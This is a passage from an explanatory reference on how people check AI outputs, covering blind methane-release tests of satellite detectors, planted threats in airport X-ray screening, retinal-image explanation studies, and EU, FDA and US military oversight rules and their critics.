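The researchers trained a network on about 3,300 photographs, then studied heatmaps, which mostly highlighted the blood vessels and the optic disc, where the optic nerve leaves the eye. They also generated images that the network would rate as more male or more female. The "male" versions had extra vessel-like tubes and a sharper disc. From these impressions, the researchers wrote down 14 hypotheses, such as that men's vessels have more branches.

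Researchers measured the 14 features in 100 new photographs, and nine differed between men and women as expected. Five of those nine held up in another 400 photographs. Men had longer vessels with more branches and junctions, more vessel coverage in one quarter of the retina, and a darker area around the optic disc. The remaining nine of the 14 features, including the sharper disc, failed one of the two tests, so experts relying only on their impressions of the heatmaps and generated images would have been wrong more often than right.

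The differences were small. Male eyes averaged 349 vessel junctions and female eyes 333, with a standard deviation of more than 50 in each group. Given one male and one female eye, guessing that the one with more junctions is male would be right only about 58% of the time.

Twenty-six eye doctors and 31 people without medical expertise then looked at 100 pairs of photographs and chose the male eye in each. After about 15 minutes of training, which included a description of the features and 50 practice pairs with feedback, they repeated the test.

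| Group | Correct before training | Correct after training |
|---|---|---|
| Eye doctors | 51.6% | 65.9% |
| Non-experts | 52.0% | 66.2% |

The network had an AUC of 0.73, so it would choose correctly in about 73% of such pairs. People had therefore learned to do much of what the network could do. Medical experience made no difference, which suggests that discovering the features was harder than seeing them.

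However, an earlier model trained on about 1.8 million photographs had an AUC of 0.97, so people did not learn most of the signal in the retina. *Predicting sex from retinal fundus photographs using automated deep learning*, a 2021 study, found that its model's accuracy fell from 85% to 69% when the fovea, the centre of sharp vision, was diseased, yet none of the five confirmed features involves the fovea. Delavari and colleagues showed that the features differ between men and women, but not that the network uses them. Every participant also received feedback during practice, so some of the improvement may have come from practice rather than the description.

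Other teaching experiments have had smaller effects. *Beyond Proxy Metrics* (2026) describes one by Warren and colleagues in which people learned to predict blood alcohol levels. Those who had seen counterfactual explanations later scored 63.6% on new cases, compared with 59.0% for a control group.

A radiologist who learned to see part of REDMOD's signal could judge a scan before looking at the score and notice when the score differed from that judgment. This would work only if part of the signal were visible, such as a slight change in the outline of the pancreas. If the signal exists only as an average over thousands of noisy measurements, training won't make it visible. Researchers would also have to wait years for outcomes to test each hypothesis, whereas a patient's sex is already in the records.

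### Finding faults during development

Defenders of explanations reply that explanations do more than help with individual decisions. Fok and Weld limit their argument to those decisions and accept that explanations can help developers find faults and auditors examine a model. The review *AI-driven multimodal retinal imaging for early detection and risk stratification* recommends using heatmaps to check that a model attends to plausible structures, such as blood vessels, rather than artefacts.

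Unlike a reviewer with one case, a developer can compare explanations across many cases and rerun the model on altered inputs. Suppose heatmaps for 1,000 alarms show a bright spot on a printed label in 300 of them. A reviewer who saw one of these maps might dismiss it as odd, but the developer can see the pattern. The developer can then erase the label and run the model again. If 250 of the 300 alarms disappear, this shows that the model was relying on the label, even if the heatmaps were only roughly faithful.

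*Mitigating Clever Hans Strategies in Image Classifiers through Generating Counterexamples* (2025) proposes that developers use generated images in a similar way, to reduce a model's reliance on shortcuts. Clever Hans was a horse that seemed to do arithmetic but was responding to its questioner's body language.

The reply is convincing for faults in specific parts of the image. It is weaker for shortcuts spread across the whole image, such as a scanner's characteristic noise, because a heatmap may look normal even when the model uses them. Tahiliani and colleagues also recommend comparing explanations from more than one training run, since one model's ranking may not apply to the next.

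Developers can share what they learn with reviewers in a simpler form than a heatmap. If tests show that a methane model often mistakes road junctions for gas, an analyst who knows this and sees a junction in the ordinary photograph has a specific reason to doubt the model's outline.

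## Testing against known truth: methane releases and planted cases

An analyst who knows that a model mistakes road junctions for methane can allow for it, but somebody first has to measure how often the model is wrong. Analysts' labels on satellite images can't fully establish the error rate, because the analysts can't see the gas either. A tester can instead release a metered amount of methane and ask people to judge from the satellite data whether any was there.

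These tests are single-blind. The testers know how much gas they released, but they withhold the figures until all the analysts have answered. On some satellite passes they release nothing, because otherwise an analyst could get a perfect score by reporting a plume every time.

### The 2022 test in Arizona

*Single-blind test of nine methane-sensing satellite systems from three continents* (Sherwin, El Abbadi and colleagues, 2024) describes a test in the desert near Casa Grande, Arizona, in October and November 2022. Testers from Stanford University timed 82 releases to satellite passes and set some to zero. The gas flowed from trailers through a meter and out of a stack, much like gas from an unlit flare. Six teams of analysts submitted 134 estimates.

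| Outcome | Estimates |
|---|---|
| Gas released, team detected it | 46 |
| Gas released, team missed it | 41 |
| No gas, team reported none | 34 |
| No gas, team reported a plume | 0 |
| Satellite not pointed at the site, so no image | 13 |

Excluding the 13 cases that had no image, the teams detected gas in 46 of 87 cases, or 53%. That figure depends heavily on which satellites were included. Sentinel-2 and Landsat, which map the whole world and can usually detect only leaks of at least a tonne an hour, accounted for 25 of the 41 misses.

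The absence of false alarms in the 34 answers on blank scenes doesn't rule out a false-positive rate as high as 8%. If each answer had a probability p of being a false alarm, the chance of getting all 34 right would be (1 − p)³⁴, which stays above 5% as long as p is below about 8.4%. At a false-positive rate of 8%, and with gas in only 1% of scenes, about 6% of reported plumes would be real. The 34 answers also weren't fully independent, because several teams often analysed the same image. If they came from only 15 images (an invented number) and teams analysing the same image always made the same mistakes, the limit would rise from 8.4% to 18%.

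All the teams also knew exactly where the stack was, so they had to judge only one spot in each image. Some of their methane maps had patches over a nearby highway and a body of water that were as bright as the real plume. An analyst searching an unfamiliar area would have to decide whether each patch was methane, but these teams could ignore them. They could also compare the other satellite images with one taken on a public holiday, when they could be fairly sure that no gas was flowing. One team detected a release of only 33 kilograms an hour, but Sherwin and colleagues could not conclude that anyone would find a leak that small in the field.

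The whole test released 7.7 tonnes of methane. More than 1,000 known sources worldwide have each emitted at least that much in a single hour, so the environmental harm is a poor reason not to run such tests.

### A full year of releases

The Stanford group ran a much larger test at Casa Grande throughout 2025. Fifteen teams from nine countries analysed images from 11 satellites, which the testers had matched with 481 releases (Heath, 2026, *Satellites accurately detect methane emissions in large-scale test*). When there were few clouds and moderate wind, the instruments reliably detected leaks of about 50 to 200 kilograms an hour.

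Detection depended mostly on the type of satellite. In clear weather, instruments built for methane detected 92% to 100% of the plumes, according to the idw press release *Spezielle Sensoren erfassen Methanwolken bei klarem Wetter nahezu lückenlos* (2026). Instruments adapted from other uses detected 62% to 88%, and general land-mapping satellites detected 29% to 37%.

The same press release gives a figure of 79% false alarms for AI-based analysis. This is probably the AI methods' share of all false alarms rather than their false alarm rate. That share is 82% on the counts in the supplement to the preprint, *Unlocking credible space-based methane sensing through a year-long single-blind test*. AI-based methods raised 58 false alarms in 302 analyses of blank scenes (19.2%), while other methods raised 13 in 317 (4.1%). The difference in rates was statistically significant for Sentinel-2 and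 Landsat but not for the other satellites.

All 58 came from three companies, and 34 of them from one, so "AI" is too broad a label. The table shows how six of the teams did with Sentinel-2.

| Team | Releases detected | False alarms on blank scenes |
|---|---|---|
| Orbio Earth (AI) | 38 of 50 | 23 of 42 |
| Momentick (AI) | 37 of 69 | 12 of 63 |
| Geolabe (AI, one quarter of the year only) | 8 of 13 | 1 of 13 |
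| Kayrros (outlines drawn by hand) | 12 of 69 | 0 of 62 |
| United Nations (AI with human review) | 1 of 63 | 0 of 59 |
| Nanjing University (semi-automatic) | 0 of 67 | 0 of 63 |

The detection and false-alarm rates mean little separately. Orbio Earth's model detected the largest share of releases (76%), but it also reported gas in 55% of the blank scenes. The likelihood ratio of its reports was therefore only about 1.4, so a report would raise a 10% probability of a leak to about 13%. Nanjing University's team reported no plumes with Sentinel-2, so it had no false alarms but also detected no releases.

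Developers' own tests can make a model look much better. Orbio Earth reports that, on data from earlier campaigns at the same site, its model detected 10 of 13 releases and raised no false alarms on 22 blank scenes. The company may have got better results because it used a different version of the model. The developers could also have known the right answers for some of those releases, because the testers had already published their records of them.

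Even the best results are incomplete. Carbon Mapper, which analyses data from the methane satellite Tanager-1, was right about all 31 releases and all five blank scenes, but with so few blank scenes, its true false-positive rate could be as high as 45%. GHGSat, which runs its own methane satellites, lost 42 of its 107 observations to cloud, although the testers had chosen the site partly for its clear skies. The published detection rates exclude those cloudy days.

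As in 2022, the teams knew the location. SRON, a Dutch research institute, said it could sometimes see a faint signal at the stack that it would not have confidently reported in normal work. Catalogues of real plumes also suggest that detection is harder in the field. Small leaks are more common than large ones, yet Tanager-1's public catalogue for the Permian Basin, a US oil region, has fewer plumes of 100 to 200 kilograms an hour than of 200 to 300. The satellite has probably missed many of the smaller ones.

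### Tests on the ground in France

Participants in a French test had less of that advance knowledge. *Controlled release testing of commercially available methane emission measurement technologies* (McManemin, Juéry and colleagues, 2026) reports 2024 tests of eight commercial systems at a site near Pau owned by the oil company TotalEnergies. Participants knew when each release started and stopped, but not its rate or which of several points the gas came from.

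Half of the systems raised no false alarms, and the others raised one each. Each system had so few blank releases that one false alarm could mean a false-positive rate as high as 11%. Only one satellite operator took part, with a single usable release, so the results are weak evidence about satellites. The drones and ground instruments all detected leaks of less than 1 kilogram an hour. A drone could therefore provide strong independent evidence about a plume in a satellite image if it arrived before the leak stopped.

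### What agreement between analysts proves

Controlled releases are expensive and cover few places, so researchers also compare analysts with one another. Data Foundation's *Methane Plume Detection and Quantification Intercomparison Analysis Based on EMIT Measurements* compares teams that worked on data from NASA's EMIT instrument. It names controlled releases as the next step, because they would measure accuracy (how close results are to the truth) as well as precision (how closely results agree with each other). A follow-up, Data Foundation's *Methane Plume Detection and Quantification on Intercomparison Analysis* (2026), gave teams identical data from the German satellite EnMAP and included controlled releases.

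If two analysts give opposite answers about the same scene, at least one is wrong, but comparing them doesn't show which. In the 2022 test, one team classified every usable Sentinel-2 release correctly, another missed one, and a third detected none, all from the same data. Without the flow meter, nobody could have told whether the first team was skilful or seeing plumes that weren't there.

Agreement between analysts can be just as uninformative. The satellite company Maxar, one of the teams in 2022, estimated leak rates that rose and fell closely with the true ones but were about 2.3 times too high. After submitting its results, Maxar found that it had misread an outdated library of methane's absorption. A second analyst who made the same mistake would have agreed with Maxar almost perfectly. Analysts' own error margins would not have revealed the problem either. Across all teams, ranges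 meant to contain the true leak rate 95% of the time did so only 70% of the time.

Large catalogues can also differ widely. Two groups searched the same year's data, and one found 1,060 plumes while the other found 3,233. The longer list might include many false plumes, or the shorter one might miss many real ones. The groups may also have counted differently, for example if one treated a broken plume as two.

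If both lists contained only real plumes, their overlap would give a rough estimate of how many both groups had missed:

estimated total = plumes on list 1 × plumes on list 2 ÷ plumes on both lists

Suppose 800 plumes appeared on both lists (an invented number). The second group would have found 800 of the first group's 1,060, or about 75%. If it found the same share of all plumes, its 3,233 plumes would imply a total of about 4,280. The two lists together would contain 3,493, so both groups would have missed about 790. But this assumes they missed plumes independently. If both overlooked the same faint plumes over dark ground, the number missed would be higher.

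### From an AI proposal to a UN notice

The UN's Methane Alert and Response System depends on analysts' judgement every day. The spectrometer model described at the start of this reference is part of that system. *Artificial intelligence for methane detection* (Mateo-Garcia, Allen and colleagues, 2025) describes another model, MARS-S2L, which searches Sentinel-2 and Landsat images.

Each morning the model processes new images of more than 3,800 sites. It estimates the probability of a methane plume from each new image, an earlier cloud-free image and wind data. Analysts see the result beside the site's earlier predictions. If they confirm a recent plume and can trace it to a facility, the UN sends the government and the operator a report with a picture, the location and an estimated leak rate. A few days later, a case manager asks what the operator found.

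From January 2024 to February 2026, 2,776 of the model's detections led to notices. One was for a leak in Libya that nobody had known about until the model flagged it. The operator traced the gas to tanks of drilling mud, which gave the UN ground truth about that case. Mateo-Garcia and colleagues list six persistent leaks that operators stopped during the first 20 months.

At 697 sites that were not in its training data, the model found 78% of plumes and wrongly flagged 8% of images without one. Analysts had labelled 1,813 of the 43,529 images in the full test set as containing a plume. The table gives rough results for that set at two settings, calculated from the model's published rates.

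| Probability needed for a flag | True flags | False flags | PPV | Plumes missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1,430 | 3,340 | 30% | 380 |
| 0.98 | 1,050 | 420 | 72% | 760 |

At the lower setting, about seven in ten flags are false alarms that analysts have to reject. The developers accept this because they want to miss as few plumes as possible. The model still saves work, because analysts would have to look through 22 times as many images to find 500 plumes without it.

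Růžička and colleagues report that combining several models cut false detections by over 74% for spectrometers such as EMIT. The figures given earlier imply a cut of 58%, so the larger number presumably comes from a different comparison. Fewer false detections save analysts' time, but neither figure measures how many plumes the models missed.

### What the analysts add

Besides checking the AI, the analysts have to work out whom to notify, because no complete, current database shows who owns each oil and gas site. Mateo-Garcia and colleagues give the missing ownership data as the reason the UN can't fully automate its notices.

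The analysts also seem good at rejecting false plumes. In the 2025 blind test, the UN team raised no false alarms in 102 analyses of blank scenes from five satellite systems, which suggests that its false-alarm rate is below about 3%. The three companies behind the 58 false alarms also used AI. However, the test recorded only each team's final answers, so it can't show whether the UN's analysts removed false plumes that the model had proposed or the model proposed none.

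Analyst review did not make up for a weak signal. The UN team detected 55 of 66 releases with the three spectrometers but only 4 of 91 with Sentinel-2 and Landsat. Most of the releases were probably too small for those two satellites, and an analyst can't recover a plume that the sensor barely recorded. A cautious analyst might also reject a faint but real plume that the model had found. That caution may be sensible for an organisation that writes to governments, but it lowers sensitivity.

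The 78% detection rate is only the share of visible plumes that the model found, because analysts created the labels from satellite images. Mateo-Garcia and colleagues also ran the model on Stanford's earlier releases, which a flow meter had measured. It found every release above 3 tonnes an hour but only 5 of the 13 between 0.75 and 2 tonnes an hour.

### The scenes that nobody reviews

The developers could estimate how many plumes the model missed only because analysts had also labelled images that it did not flag. In daily work, a team short of time will look mainly at the images it flags. The team can then measure the model's PPV but not its sensitivity, because it never learns about the plumes in the other images. A model that missed half of all plumes could have the same PPV as one that missed none.

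Checking a random sample of unflagged images would help estimate how many plumes the model misses. At the lower setting in the table, the model leaves about 38,800 images unflagged, and about 1% of them contain a plume. An analyst who checked 1,000 of these at random would expect to find around ten plumes, and at up to five minutes per image, the work could take 83 hours. With so few plumes, the model's sensitivity could still be anywhere between about 67% and 88%. The check would still reveal a serious decline in sensitivity, for example after a change to the satellite's processing.

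The sample would reveal only plumes that analysts can see, so occasional controlled releases would still be needed. If neither check is used and new training labels come only from flagged images, retraining gives the model no examples of the plumes it tends to miss. Its apparent accuracy could then improve while it keeps missing them.

### Planted threats in airport X-rays

Controlled releases test a sensor and its analysts in a specially arranged trial. Airports can test reviewers during ordinary work through threat image projection, in which software inserts an image of a gun, knife or bomb into the X-ray of a real passenger's bag.

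An X-ray image records how much radiation passes through each point, so the software can combine the two pictures by multiplying them. If the bag lets through 40% of the X-rays at some point and a knife lets through 10%, the bag with the knife would let through 4%. The screener sees the combined image and decides whether to stop the bag. A message then reveals that the item was a test and was never in the passenger's bag. If the screener missed it, the system shows where it was in the image.

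These tests matter because people are more likely to miss things that rarely appear. For a 2005 paper in *Nature*, Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues asked volunteers to look for tools in cluttered pictures.

| Pictures that contained a tool | Tools missed |
|---|---|
| 50% | 7% |
| 10% | 16% |
| 1% | 30% |

People who seldom find anything tend to stop searching sooner and to want stronger evidence before reporting a target. Mathias Fleck and Stephen Mitroff objected in 2007 that many of the misses were slips of the hand, and that the effect largely disappeared when people could correct their last answer. But when Michael Van Wert, Wolfe and a colleague repeated the test in 2009 with simulated baggage X-rays, people still missed many rare targets even though they could correct their answers. Wolfe's group later found the same effect in newly trained US airport screeners.

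Planted images can reduce this problem as well as measure it. If one bag in a million contains a real bomb and software adds a threat to one in 100, screeners encounter an apparent threat 10,000 times as often. As long as they can't tell planted threats from real ones, they have a reason to keep looking for both.

Researchers have used results from planted threats to study screeners' working conditions and training. Renata Meuter and Philippe Lacherez reported in 2016 that when bags arrived quickly, screeners at a major airport detected fewer planted threats later in their session at the screen. Adrian Schwaninger and colleagues found in 2007 that regular computer training helped screeners detect more planted threats at work.

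The scores count only detected threats, so the airport also has to record how many harmless bags each screener stops. Measuring one screener's detection rate also takes time. If someone detects 80 of 100 planted threats, their true detection rate could be from about 71% to 87%, and at one planted threat per 100 bags, even that estimate takes 10,000 bags. The planted threats come from a fixed library, so a screener with a high score might still miss a new kind of bomb.

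Undercover inspectors who carry mock weapons test the whole checkpoint, whereas projection tests only the person at the screen. Checkpoints can do far worse on these undercover tests. ABC News reported in 2015 that inspectors had got banned items past US airport security in 67 of 70 attempts.

If an AI also examines the bags, a threat that the software inserts before the AI's analysis tests the AI and the screener together. A threat inserted afterwards triggers no AI alarm, so it tests whether the screener can catch what the AI misses. An airport would need both kinds of test to find out whether screeners had come to depend on the alarm.

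### Fields without planted cases

Planted cases have worked in medicine on a small scale. In 2013, Karla Evans, Robyn Birdwell and Wolfe reported slipping 50 mammograms with cancer and 50 without into a hospital's normal workload. Radiologists missed 30% of these cancers, but only 12% when they read the same cases in a session where half of the mammograms showed cancer.

Few hospitals plant cases routinely. Staff have to create convincing patient records, keep them out of real statistics and make sure nobody tries to call in the fictional patients. For REDMOD, the pancreatic cancer model, a hospital could plant old scans from patients who later developed the disease. But since doctors can't see the signal, these scans would mostly test whether doctors follow the model's score.

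Methane monitoring could adopt planted cases fairly easily. MARS-S2L's developers already add simulated plumes to real images to train the model, and the UN could show similar images to its analysts, as long as someone removed them before a notice went out. But the simulation might leave out the odd shapes that make real plumes hard to judge, which would make the test less realistic.

In other fields, planted cases could be dangerous. A false track on a working Patriot battery could lead to a launch, and false signals in a live earthquake system could send an alert to millions of phones. In a refinery, a planted reading could hide a real fault or prompt an operator to shut a valve. These fields rely instead on simulators, exercises and replays of old data, where people usually know they are being tested and expect something to go wrong. An earthquake network can run recorded signals, with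 faults added, through a separate copy of its software. That would test the software's safeguards against a broken data link, but not human review, because no person reviews an alert before it goes out.

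## What law and official policy ask of the human reviewer

Controlled releases and planted cases test whether reviewers catch an AI's mistakes. Laws on AI seldom require such tests. They usually require that a person be able to oversee the system, without specifying what evidence that person must have. EU law on high-risk AI, US law on medical software and US military policy on autonomous weapons are based on different assumptions about whether the reviewer can check the AI's input.

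### Article 14 of the EU AI Act

Article 14 of the EU's AI Act, published in 2024, requires developers to design AI systems that the Act classifies as high-risk so that people can oversee them effectively. According to the European Commission's *Article 14*, which gives the amended text, overseers must be able to understand what the system can and can't do, notice when it malfunctions and interpret its output correctly. They must also be able to disregard or reverse any output and stop the system safely. The design must help them "remain aware" of automation bias. These requirements apply only as far as is appropriate and proportionate.

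The list doesn't cover the system's input. It seems to be based on the assumption that someone who understands the system and its output can tell when to overrule it. A company that sold REDMOD in Europe could arguably meet every item on the list by publishing the system's error rates, explaining its risk score, warning doctors about automation bias and letting them ignore any result. A doctor would still have no reason to reject one score and accept another.

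Article 14's warning about automation bias has a similar gap. Jovchevski, Buijsman and Neerincx (2026), in *What is Wrong With Automation Bias?*, argue that the term only makes sense if evidence against the automated output is available. They call the bias weak when people don't look at such evidence, and strong when they know of it and follow the machine anyway. A pilot who follows a wrong instruction may be biased if the instruments contradict it, but not if there is no contrary evidence. The warning can therefore help a radiologist with a readable mammogram much more than a doctor with only a REDMOD score.

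Article 14 has a stricter rule for remote biometric identification, such as picking out a person in a crowd by their face. Nobody may act on a match until at least two competent people have separately confirmed it. One of them may be the system's operator, according to a recital of the Act that the law firm Mishcon de Reya reproduces. EU or national lawmakers can lift the two-person requirement for police, migration, border control and asylum work if they consider it disproportionate.

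Suppose two reviewers each wrongly confirm 10% of false matches. If their mistakes are independent, both will confirm only 1%. But if the same blurred picture misleads them in the same way, the figure could be as high as 10%. The rule requires them to verify the match separately, but it lets them rely on the same evidence. It also covers a task where people can often see what the AI compared, yet it doesn't require a second reviewer for a methane map or a pancreas score.

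### Which systems the Act covers, and when

These duties don't apply yet because an amending law, the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed them when it took effect in July 2026. They will apply from 2 December 2027 to uses on the Act's high-risk list, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in certain regulated products, according to Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* (2026).

A company that lawfully sold at least one unit of a model before the relevant date can keep selling it without meeting the new duties, as long as the design stays the same. A private clinic could buy a mammography AI in 2030 that Article 14 doesn't cover, if the same version was already on sale in early 2028. All systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030, according to Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026).

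An AI system in a regulated product is high-risk only if the system is the product itself or a safety component of it, and if the product must undergo an outside assessment. The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) give the example of an AI that monitors gas concentrations and orders a shutdown. The Commission lists its examples for electricity, gas and water supply separately, in *Critical Infrastructure*. The table applies these rules to the kinds of system covered so far.

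| System | Probable treatment |
|---|---|
| AI that reads mammograms or CT scans | High-risk as a medical device, from August 2028 |
| AI that detects gas in a plant and shuts it down | High-risk if the equipment needs outside assessment, from August 2028 |
| AI pressure sensor in a drinking-water network | High-risk, from December 2027 |
| Grid anomaly alerts that an operator checks | Not high-risk in the draft examples |
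| AI that screens airport baggage | Under aviation-security law, so Article 14 doesn't apply directly |
| Earthquake alerts and the UN's methane alerts | Not on the high-risk list |
| Air-defence radar | Excluded if exclusively military |

The European Commission's *Scope and objectives* confirms the military exclusion, which also covers systems built solely for defence or national security. The Act doesn't cover software that only follows rules written by people, so it probably doesn't apply to a fixed alarm limit either.

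The draft examples for electricity grids are hard to reconcile. An anomaly detector is high-risk if it supports decisions about critical functions such as grid stability or shutdown. A detector is not high-risk if a human operator checks its alerts, because it then only "enriches" the operator's decision. The same product could easily fit both descriptions. If the operator's check takes the detector out of the high-risk class, the duty to make sure that the operator is able to check the alerts no longer applies.

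For a similar tool that warns of outages, the Commission argues that a false warning causes no outage and that the grid doesn't depend on the tool. The Commission overlooks operators who stop watching for trouble because the tool has given no warning, though its guidelines on regulated products count false negatives as a kind of failure. Both documents are drafts and predate the July amendments, so the examples may change.

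The AI Act might also stop applying directly to medical devices. The amendments have already moved machinery to a group of products for which the Commission must write separate AI rules by August 2028. On 3 December 2026 the European Parliament's health committee voted on a reform of medical-device law, which has not yet been enacted. The TÜV-Verband, a German association whose members test such products, warned that exemptions from the AI Act could create new risks for patients. Its members have a commercial interest in outside testing.

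Developers also have little technical guidance on what counts as effective oversight. The European Parliament's briefing *AI Act* (2025), updated in October 2026, reports that only one of the official standards for high-risk AI had appeared, the one on quality management. The others were still in development.

### The US test for medical software

The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates medical devices in the United States, including a lot of software. In the 21st Century Cures Act of 2016, Congress exempted some software that advises health professionals. To qualify, the software must work from medical information such as patient records or guidelines, and it must support a professional's decision instead of replacing it. The professional must also be able to "independently review the basis" of its advice, so that they don't rely primarily on it. Software that analyses a medical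 image, or a signal such as a heart trace, doesn't qualify.

Suppose a program recommends a lower dose of a drug because a patient's kidneys work poorly, and it displays the blood result and the dosing guideline. A doctor can read both and notice if the recommendation doesn't follow from them, so the law treats the doctor as the safeguard. Nobody can check REDMOD's 40 texture features this way. Software like REDMOD remains a device, and the FDA normally examines evidence of its safety and performance before a company can sell it.

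Of the three rules, only this one depends on whether the reviewer can check the AI's output. But its exclusion of images is broader than that reasoning requires. An AI that marks a possible aneurysm also counts as a device, even though an experienced radiologist can look at the artery and dismiss the mark.

"Independent review" in this law also doesn't require independent evidence. If the laboratory mixed up two patients' blood samples, the doctor and the program would be working from the same wrong result. The doctor could confirm that the advice followed from the data but not that the data were right.

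The FDA has issued guidance on what doctors need for such a review. In the 2022 version, it asked developers to describe in plain language the intended patients, the inputs, the algorithm's logic and the evidence behind it. It also warned that a doctor may not have time to review the basis of urgent advice, and that time pressure makes automation bias more likely. In January 2026, the FDA relaxed the rules for software that gives a single recommendation instead of several options. It said it didn't intend to enforce device requirements against such software if only one option was clinically appropriate and the software met the other conditions. The exclusion of images and signals remained because it is in the law, and only Congress can remove it.

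The FDA can authorise medical image software as a device on evidence of its accuracy across many patients, but this doesn't give the doctor a way to check an individual score. The doctor may then have to act on a score with no visible basis, in effect relying on the regulator's review of the software in place of their own review of the case. That is reasonable if the tests were good and local patients resemble those in the tests, but the doctor still can't tell from the regulator's review which patient has the wrong score.

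### The US directive on autonomous weapons

The US Defense Department's main policy on autonomous weapons is Directive 3000.09, which it issued in 2012 and revised in January 2023. The directive requires that the weapons be designed to let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", but it doesn't define "appropriate". In a 2018 paper for UN talks on the subject, the US government called the term flexible and said that human judgment doesn't require manual control of the weapon.

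A commander might exercise this judgment by deciding where and when to switch a system on. For example, someone who confirms that no friendly aircraft will be nearby and then allows a missile battery to fire automatically for an hour has made a judgment about force, even if nobody examines each target. The directive therefore assumes that the commander knows from testing how the weapon will behave, not that an operator can check the radar's input.

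Testers must show that the weapon works as expected in realistic conditions, against opponents who adapt. The weapon must finish an attack within the time and area that the commander intended. If it can't, it must stop or request the operator's input. Developers must test again after significant changes, including those that result from machine learning. The controls must be easy for trained operators to understand and must show the system's status. A display that warned a ship's crew that its identification equipment had failed would help meet the requirement to show status.

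The directive requires senior officials to approve most autonomous weapons before development and again before use. It exempts some supervised systems that defend bases, vehicles or ships against attacks too fast or too numerous for people to handle. Patriot and Aegis broadly fit that description, but the Patriot shootdowns of 2003 showed that supervision may achieve little when the crew can't judge whether the system has labeled a target correctly.

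Recent legislation has mostly added reporting requirements. In December 2024 Congress required annual reports through 2029 on the approval and deployment of lethal autonomous weapons. A year later it also required to be notified when the directive is waived. Neither law defines appropriate judgment or requires independent evidence that a target is hostile.

### The case against human-oversight rules

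In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), Ben Green of the University of Michigan examined 41 such policies. Green argues that people can't reliably provide the oversight these policies require, and that a nominal human check makes it easier for governments to adopt faulty algorithms. Green would require agencies to show in advance that the algorithm is suitable and that the proposed oversight works. Much of Green's evidence comes from algorithms such as risk scores for defendants, where officials can at least read the case file, so the objection is stronger when the reviewer can't read the sensor data.

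The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish argues in *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019) that after an accident involving an automated system, the nearest human can take the blame despite having had little control. This protects the technology and its makers, much as a car's crumple zone protects the driver by absorbing the force of a crash. One of Elish's cases is Three Mile Island, where the operators had a misleading indicator light. The official inquiry looked beyond the operators, so this shifting of blame isn't inevitable.

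Rebecca Crootof, Margot Kaminski and Nicholson Price write in *Humans in the Loop* (2023) that lawmakers often require a human without deciding what the human is for. A reviewer needs evidence and time to correct errors, but the law can make someone responsible without giving them either. The AI Act puts its duties on the companies that develop and use AI, not on individual reviewers, but it doesn't protect reviewers from being blamed in a malpractice claim or a disciplinary inquiry.

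The distinction Jovchevski and colleagues draw also affects blame, because they associate weak automation bias with negligence. Calling a mistake automation bias implies that the person could have discovered it. They apply this to Lavender, software that Israel's military used in Gaza to produce lists of possible targets. Reports suggest that analysts sometimes spent only a few seconds on each target. They argue that if the analysts had no reasonable chance to verify a target, the resulting deaths came from wrongful use or misuse of the system, not from automation bias. That places responsibility mainly on whoever set up the task.

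### The reply: specify what oversight needs

Defenders of oversight accept much of this but blame poor design. Gaube and colleagues acknowledge in their 2026 framework that oversight may sometimes be impossible and that a bad arrangement can give people responsibility without the power to prevent harm. They define oversight as effective when it makes harms fewer or less severe. For oversight to be effective, an organisation has to assign the task to particular people, train them, and give them enough time, the authority to intervene, and information about the risks they are supposed to monitor.

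The AI Act covers part of this list. Article 26 requires organisations that use high-risk AI to choose overseers with the necessary competence, training and authority, and to support them. It doesn't specifically mention time or access to evidence.

Gaube and colleagues also divide the work among several people. In their example of an AI that looks for bleeding on head scans, a radiologist reviews individual results, a senior radiologist audits the decisions, and a safety officer watches for a decline in the AI's performance. This answers part of the criticism, because a hospital that used REDMOD could compare its flags with later diagnoses and withdraw the model if it did badly, even though no doctor could check an individual score. But the comparison would take years and come too late for patients whom the model had already misled.

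The framework is a design proposal rather than an experiment, so it doesn't show how often such arrangements work. Regulators could find out by testing them. *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (2025) describes methods ranging from simple checklists to expensive trials. A checklist can confirm that a manual mentions automation bias, while a trial can measure whether reviewers improve the results.

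Suppose testers prepare 200 cases and the AI is right on 160, so anyone who copied it would score 80%. Reviewers accept 95% of its correct outputs, or 152. If they also catch half of its 40 mistakes, they get 172 cases right, or 86%. If they catch only four, they get 156 right, or 78%, which is worse than copying the AI. Reviewers with the same training and the same stop button could produce either result.

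### What a demand for independent evidence would change

Under Article 14, a developer would have to name at least one source of evidence that doesn't share the AI's sensor, data link or model, and report how often that source agrees with the AI when the AI is right and when it is wrong. A water company might install a second pressure gauge of a different type. One of the two people checking a biometric match could use an identity document instead of the same camera picture. The joint guidance on AI in industrial plants already comes close by advising staff to compare AI output with other sensors, but it is voluntary.

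For medical devices, the FDA could require the maker to specify a follow-up test and show how well it works at the point when the AI flags a patient. PANDA's makers could probably meet this requirement with a scan that uses contrast dye. REDMOD's makers couldn't yet, because a tumour may not be visible until a year or two after the flag. The FDA could limit such a model to research until a follow-up test existed, but this would delay a tool that might save lives. Alternatively, it could approve the model based on a trial showing that flagged patients did better overall, without claiming that doctors had verified each flag.

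The weapons directive would have to require a second means of identification before a crew fired, such as a visual sighting or another unit's radar on a separate data link. Crews would also need to know when either source had failed. A crew may not have time for a second identification against a ballistic missile, so commanders would have to decide beforehand which threats a battery may engage on radar data alone, and keep friendly aircraft out of the airspace where it may do so. The commanders would then be responsible for that decision, rather than an operator who had ten seconds to judge a symbol on a screen.
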